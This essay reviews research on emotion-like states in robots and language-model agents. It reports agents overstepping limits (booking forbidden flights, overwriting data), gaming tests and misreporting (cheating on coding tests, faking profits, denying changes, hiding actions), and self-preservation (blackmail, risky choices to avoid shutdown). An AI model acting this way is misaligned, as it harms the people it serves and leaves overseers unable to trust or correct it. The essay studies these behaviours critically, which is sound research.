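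The bots faced three versions of the dish. In one, the rough estimate was good enough to bring the bot close to the food. Selection favoured a constant backward push that kept the body from turning and left it just inside the feeding area. Steering by the sensors would have worked better, but the constant push was easier to find. In another version, the estimate was out of date and the constant push no longer worked. The controllers in the three runs learned to use their sensors and spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time near food, compared with 40.5 per cent for the best constant push and 67.4 per cent for a controller that Shkolnikov wrote by hand.

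In the last version, he swapped left and right in the food sensor halfway through. Frozen controllers, which could no longer change, steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Populations that kept changing recovered in all three runs and did better than the best constant push. When he instead moved the food to a different source, the changing populations spent 54 to 80 per cent of their time near it, compared with 17 to 43 per cent for the frozen controllers.

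The experiment separated adaptive control from general reasoning and from task-specific rewards for the controller. The controllers were still optimised through selection by survival, as Shkolnikov acknowledges. Each controller stayed the same throughout its life, so only the population adapted. Three runs per condition are too few to show how this method compares with others.

The tests also included no reasoner that could conflict with the drive. Shkolnikov says he has not tested the id and ego together, or the safeguards he proposes around them. The results therefore can't show which of the two would control the action on the ramp outside radiology, or whether a capable ego would interfere with the id.

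The backward push and the swapped sensor suggest why the safeguards would be necessary. A drive that keeps whatever helps it persist can settle on a trick its designer never intended, and a drive that can unlearn a bad habit might also unlearn a good one. Shkolnikov would therefore keep hard limits and permissions outside both the id and the ego. The id could favour an action and the ego could plan it, but a separate, fixed system would decide whether the agent had the authority to carry it out. The id could not extend its own permissions or erase the record of its actions. In the hospital, the robot might decide for itself whether to climb the ramp with a warm motor, but a controller that neither its fear nor its planner could alter would keep it from driving into a patient.

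## Testing what emotion-like states do in current agents

The designer of the hospital robot can't tell whether its fear of heat works just by watching it stop on the ramp, because a robot with a faulty planner might stop there too. She needs to know whether the fear rises and falls with the motor's temperature, and whether changing only the fear changes what the robot does. The effect should also last as long as the need does, even if the robot turns to another task in the meantime. The robot should also do better with the fear than with a simpler mechanism.

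Most of the recent measurements come from language models and from agents that use them to plan and act. These measurements provide good evidence that changing an internal state can change behaviour, but much less evidence about whether the state tracks a need, lasts, or benefits the agent.

### Four ways to give a language model an emotion-like state

Suppose a language model does the robot's planning, and the designer wants it to care more about its battery as the charge falls.

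She could write "you are worried about your battery" in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This can change behaviour a great deal, but the worry lasts only while the sentence stays in the prompt, and it is just as strong when the battery is full. Giving the worry a number may not help. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models often respond less well to emotions given as numbers than to emotions described in words.

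She could instead change the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) describes a common method called steering. Researchers find a direction by comparing the activations for text that conveys one emotion with those for other emotions and for neutral text, then add a push in that direction at every token. The push doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so when it stops, the only trace is the text the model has already written. The researchers choose the push's strength, so it doesn't change with the battery either.

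Training does change the weights, so its effects carry over from one conversation to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Afterwards, its representations of brooding, reflective and gloomy states were more active, and its representations of playful, exuberant and spiteful states were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting prompts. It lasts, but it is closer to a temperament than to a drive, which would grow when the agent lacked something and fade once the agent got it.

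An outside controller is an ordinary program that stores a number such as the battery shortfall, updates it from the sensor and uses it whenever the model is about to act. The number persists between conversations and changes with the need, so this is the only one of the four methods that provides a drive without further work. A controller that only writes the number into the prompt may have little effect, since the models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests often drifted from set points in their instructions. A controller that interrupts the model or subtracts points from its options would be more reliable. The Lego robots with artificial hormones worked roughly like this, and so would Shkolnikov's untested combination of id and ego.

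### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found their emotion representations in several steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion.
2. They recorded the model's activations as it processed each story, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
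3. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They removed the patterns that also dominated emotionally neutral text.

This left one direction, or "emotion vector", for each word. To check that the vectors responded to meaning, the researchers gave the model messages that differed only in a number. The "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000.

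The vectors also changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating also used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors associated with high scores in the unmodified model were the ones that raised scores when the researchers added them.

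In one test, the model played an assistant that read a company's emails and discovered that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it toward "desperate", at one twentieth the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it equally strongly toward "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested.

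They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from strongly suppressing desperation to strongly adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. In one task, the model had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated by checking whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if they were, applying a formula to the whole list. Adding desperation left no sign of distress in the model's written working, while suppressing calm produced text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

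Making the model happier isn't enough to make it safe. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, and removing nervousness increased it. Adding a little anger also increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, so it no longer had leverage. Adding calm reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, while suppressing calm made it harsh.

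These results are strong evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, at least when researchers manipulate them, but poor evidence of lasting motivation. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current text, and the researchers found no activity that continuously represented the assistant's own mood. A classifier they trained to detect a character's hidden emotion did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The model might still keep track of a mood by attending to earlier text.

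Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and story characters, so an active "afraid" vector isn't enough to show that the model itself is afraid, even in a functional sense.

### Emotions or situations

Finding an emotion in a model's activations is easier than it sounds. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a test with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. Averaging the vectors of the words in an online comment was enough to detect 27 emotions fairly well. Given one comment with an emotion and one without, the method scored the one with the emotion higher about 80 per cent of the time. Removing every comment that named an emotion lowered that figure by only about one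 percentage point. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that occur near "desperate", even if that word is missing.

This weakens the argument that a model must have a rich concept of desperation if researchers can detect it in stories that avoid the word. It doesn't explain the Tylenol result as easily, and it doesn't weaken the evidence from the steering experiments, because a word list can't produce behavior such as blackmail.

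In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) also questions the steering evidence. Peiris suggests that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being observed, and that the emotion vectors pick these up because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work by making the model's situation look hopeless. Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's report about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, desperation rose before the model cheated on a task and fell once it found a shortcut. In other episodes, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely.

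Some of Peiris's evidence is unconvincing. A motive can affect behavior without showing, as fear does in a robot with no face, so the fact that the desperate model cheated without sounding desperate is weak evidence against desperation as the cause. Peiris also finds it odd that "satisfied" became active as the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs. Peiris's better evidence is that "paranoid", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a character trait, both made the model stop and think before a destructive action. A representation of "this needs care" would explain both effects.

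Peiris sensibly proposes checking the emotion vectors in two episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic published an analysis of these episodes using other internal features, but no readings of the emotion vectors. If those vectors showed no change while features for concealment were active, an engineer who monitored only emotions would miss the deception, though desperation might still cause cheating in other cases.

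The difference would affect what the hospital robot's designer monitors and repairs. If the planner cuts corners because of the schedule itself, which it can't meet, steering it toward calm may change only its tone. Removing two deliveries from the schedule would help under either explanation.

### Positive, aroused or in control

In April 2026, Sun and colleagues tried a coarser kind of steering on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They scored each emotional state from −10 to 10 on valence, arousal (how activated the state is) and dominance (how much in control). They gave the model the same tasks with opposite emotional labels and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features, to find the features that changed most. They then adjusted those features directly, leaving the prompt unchanged.

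Moderate settings usually worked best. On logic, coding and mathematics, mild arousal improved the success rate by 4.7 per cent over the neutral state, and positive valence improved it by an average of 3.4 per cent. The model gave a usable answer within the length limit 33.1 per cent more often with positive valence than with negative. For a simple agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and executing, slightly negative valence worked better than positive. Overall success rose by 16 per cent with slightly negative valence, 16.7 per cent with mild arousal and 28 per cent with mild dominance. Steering mainly affected planning and deciding, and had little effect on execution.

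In safety tests, slightly negative valence reduced the risk of harmful, biased or made-up output by 52.7 per cent, low arousal by 21.7 per cent, and high dominance by 68.3 per cent. But at high dominance the model often replied that it couldn't answer, so part of that reduction may come from the model answering less often.

The gains are probably overstated, because Sun and colleagues compared the best of several settings with neutral. If six settings all had a true success rate of 50 per cent and each was tested on its own 200 tasks, the best score would be more than four points above 50 per cent on average, by luck alone.

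The experiment has a valuable control, though, in which the researchers adjusted randomly chosen features on a set of logic questions. The gap between the best and worst valence settings was 34.1 per cent of the average score with the emotion features, 3.4 per cent with random features, and 6.6 per cent with half of each. The size of the effect therefore depends on which features are adjusted. But the control can't rule out that the emotion features represent something other than emotion, such as a tendency to keep writing, which would also change how often the model finishes an answer.

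### Agents under task pressure

Two studies from March 2026 put agents in difficult situations, at least initially without altering their activations. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which following the rules conflicted with achieving the goal. In one, a traveller urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 09:00, but the agent is not allowed to book flights. After several searches, it learns that the fastest train arrives five hours late. It then reasons that the urgency justifies an exception and books a flight.

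The tests covered travel planning, websites, software tools and a medical scenario, and measured the share of rules each agent followed and the share of goals it reached.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
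| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. That fits GPT-4o, which broke more rules and reached more goals. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other capable model, broke more rules and reached fewer goals, as did the two Qwen models. The researchers think the smallest model mostly forgot its rules. All five models are old, and even under low pressure none followed more than about 70% of the rules.

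When the researchers removed the urgent language from a task with the same dead end, the agent apologised and said no permitted route was available. This is the right comparison, but they present it as a case study, without a rate. They also tried shielding the planner from urgent messages and failing tools. Gemini's drop in rule-keeping shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 16.6 to 14.6. If perceived pressure were the whole cause, the shielding should have removed most of the drop in both models. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plans increased its drop slightly, to 18 points.

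Jiang and Tang use the term "agentic pressure" for circumstances in which an agent's options run out as the consequences of failure get worse. They say it is not a psychological state inside the model.

### Agents under threat of shutdown

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four language models manage a company's accounts. They told each model that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might go unchecked. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Each model completed the five-year scenario five times.

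All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate. Of the 60 reports for the loss-making years, 31 showed an invented profit, and in 23 cases the model also overwrote the original data. Three of the four models later denied having changed the data, even when the researchers showed them evidence.

The profitable years show that the models could do the accounts. They don't isolate the effect of the threat, because a model might also invent a profit to please the board. Testing the threat's effect would require loss-making years in which nobody threatens to dismiss the model.

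The researchers then built 1,000 scenarios, each with a safe choice that could lead to the AI's shutdown and a risky one that would preserve it at other people's expense. They asked 20 models to give two answers, a "superficial thought" to show users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the risky option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 2.9 per cent of its hidden answers, but refused to answer about a third of the time.

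It isn't clear that the hidden answers show what a model really thinks, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to find that out. When the test asked for two answers, Qwen3-8B chose the risky option in 25.8 per cent of its hidden answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 45.9 per cent. When they simplified the test and asked for a single answer, the rates fell to 8.2 and 4.1 per cent. Asking a model for its secret thoughts while threatening to switch it off may prompt it to role-play a villain.

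A few added sentences telling Qwen3-8B that its mission mattered most and that shutdown would make it useless also raised its rate of risky choices from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. The researchers then looked for a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to self-preservation. In three small models, adding this direction made risky choices more common and subtracting it made them rarer.

### A drive, or an imitation of people under stress

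Across the four models, 7 of 20 reports were false in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. This rise hints at a drive to survive, which should grow with the danger, but it could have other causes. Once a model has invented one profit, the next year's figures have to be consistent with it. The instructions also threatened dismissal only after repeated losses, so understanding them would be enough to produce the same rise.

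Imitation explains more of the evidence than a concern for survival does. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that language models are trained on human writing and then taught to act as a character with human-like traits. That writing includes many people who lie when their jobs are at risk and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. Imitation would also explain why the wording matters so much. Jiang and Tang's agents broke rules even when nothing threatened them, so a concern for survival can't be the only cause.

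However, imitation and motivation aren't strict alternatives. A model acts by playing a character, so whatever makes the character desperate can lead the model to falsify a company's accounts, even if the desperation is imitated. The studies haven't shown a concern that persists when the text no longer mentions it, or one that subsides once the agent is safe. Goldenberg and Gross would also want to see the concern reorganise the model's processing for a whole episode. For now, these results look more like learned responses to a familiar kind of scene than a standing drive.

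Researchers could test this more directly by changing whose job is at risk. If a model invents profits just as often when a human accountant faces dismissal as when the model does, it isn't protecting itself. They could also teach the model that an unfamiliar symbol means it will stop running, without mentioning death or dismissal. A drive should still affect the model's behaviour when the symbol appears, whereas imitation of human stories should weaken as the scene looks less like them.

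### A signal that shows a robot is learning

An emotion-like signal can also help the people around a robot, including those who teach it by giving feedback. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed 816 statements from people who had watched a reinforcement learner, and found that many thought a failing robot wasn't learning at all. But a robot may learn most when it fails, because its value estimates can change well before its behaviour does. A teacher who doesn't see this may interrupt at the wrong moment.

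Their signal, called Insight, is the average size of the last few prediction errors, ignoring whether each was good or bad news:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

Each δ is the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, and N is the number of recent steps, set to 5. The hospital robot's prediction errors at the blind corner were −4, −2 and −1, so its Insight would average 2.33 over those three passes. A nurse who saw a light glow at that strength would know the robot was learning something there, even though it kept getting into trouble.

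Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot in a 64-square grid, with rewards for removing dirt and reaching the exit and a penalty for breaking vases. Insight peaked early, before the robot's results improved. It continued in fading waves after the robot had settled on a route, because values were still spreading back from the exit to earlier squares. It stayed high at the vases because the robot had learned to avoid them and hit each one too rarely for the error to shrink. The researchers compare this to trauma, though not literally.

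The light would look nearly the same whether the robot was acquiring fear or losing it, which matters on a ward. When the hospital put up the mirror and the corner became safe, the errors were 3.5, 1.75 and 0.88, for an average Insight of 2.04. Insight can also stay high when there is nothing left to learn. If a lift arrives at random, the robot will keep being surprised by it however well it knows the odds.

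Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested whether teachers understand the signal or teach better with it. Insight is also a display rather than a motive, because it affects the robot's behaviour only if a person reacts to it.

### A test plan for the hospital robot

The designer can now test the fear of heat itself. Suppose she runs four versions of the robot through 1,000 simulated shifts each and gets these invented results:

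| Version | Shifts in which the motor overheats | Deliveries per shift |
|---|---|---|
| With the fear | 40 | 46 |
| Fear removed | 120 | 50 |
| Random fear of equal strength | 110 | 44 |
| No fear, but a planner with equal computation | 50 | 48 |

When the designer removes the robot's fear mechanism, overheating triples, so the fear does something useful, though it also reduces deliveries by four a shift. If removing it had changed nothing, either the fear was never active, which she could check in the logs, or another part of the robot had taken over its function. She should also train another robot without the fear from the start. If that robot does well and only the one that lost its fear does badly, its other parts had come to rely on the fear during training, and the removal test overstates how much the robot needs it.

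*Researchers can replace the fear signal with a random one of equal strength.* The best way is to replay the fear recorded on a different shift, so that it is just as strong, frequent and long-lasting but comes at the wrong times. In the table, this hardly helps, which shows that the timing of the real fear matters. If the random fear had worked equally well, the robot would have benefited only from stopping more often, and a lower speed limit would do. With a language model, researchers can add a random direction of the same size, as Sun and colleagues did. They should also try a meaningful direction that isn't an emotion, such as carefulness. If that works just as well, the effect doesn't depend on emotion.

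*The fear should be compared with a planner given equal computation.* The planner must also get the same temperature readings, or the version with fear may do better only because it has more information. Some utility function can always reproduce the fear's choices on paper, so the test should measure which design does better on the same hardware. Here the planner has ten more overheated shifts than the version with fear, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the designer would need about 6,700 shifts with each version. If the fear helps only when computing time is short, its advantage is speed, and she could remove it after buying a faster processor. For language models, the two versions should write equally long chains of reasoning, because steering can change how long a model thinks.

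Another test is to change the environment. The designer should set the strength of the fear in one simulated building, then test it in another without adjusting it. She should also try heavier carts, which will probably make the fear more useful, and tougher motors, which will probably make it unnecessary. If the fear helps only in the first building, its strength just happened to suit that building. If it works with the heavier carts but not with the new motors, it is useful but needs someone to maintain it. With a language model, researchers can keep the facts the same and change the wording. If the agent breaks rules only when the message contains "urgent", it is responding to the word rather than the deadline.

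Testers should try to trigger the robot's fear falsely, for example by pointing a heat lamp at its temperature sensor, stepping in front of it for no reason, or slipping a note about an emergency into a document its language model reads. They should count how often the fear takes over, how long it lasts, and whether the robot still responds to a real warning afterwards. If a lamp stops the robot for a minute, the designer has a nuisance to fix, perhaps with a second sensor. If an afternoon of false alarms teaches the robot to ignore its temperature, the fear habituates too quickly. Testers should also try to suppress the fear while the motor is hot, for example by blowing cold air on the sensor.
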